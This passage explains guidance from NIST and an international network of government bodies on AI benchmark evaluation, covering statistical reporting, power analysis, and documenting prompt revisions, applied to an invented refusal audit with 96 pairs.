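A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

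The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from ten jurisdictions, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It builds on AI 800-2 and tells evaluators to check with a power analysis whether a benchmark has enough items, and to weigh the number of items and repeated trials against the budget. It also says they should document any revisions to prompts or scoring rules, the reasons for them, and their effect on the results. That record would show readers how many versions of a prompt an auditor tried.

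The network's document does not cover interpreting results, testing refusals, or evaluating how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the invented audit involves all three. Auditors who still use its advice should apply it to each branch, because a power analysis of the whole invented audit would show that 96 pairs are ample for the pooled test even though no single topic has enough.
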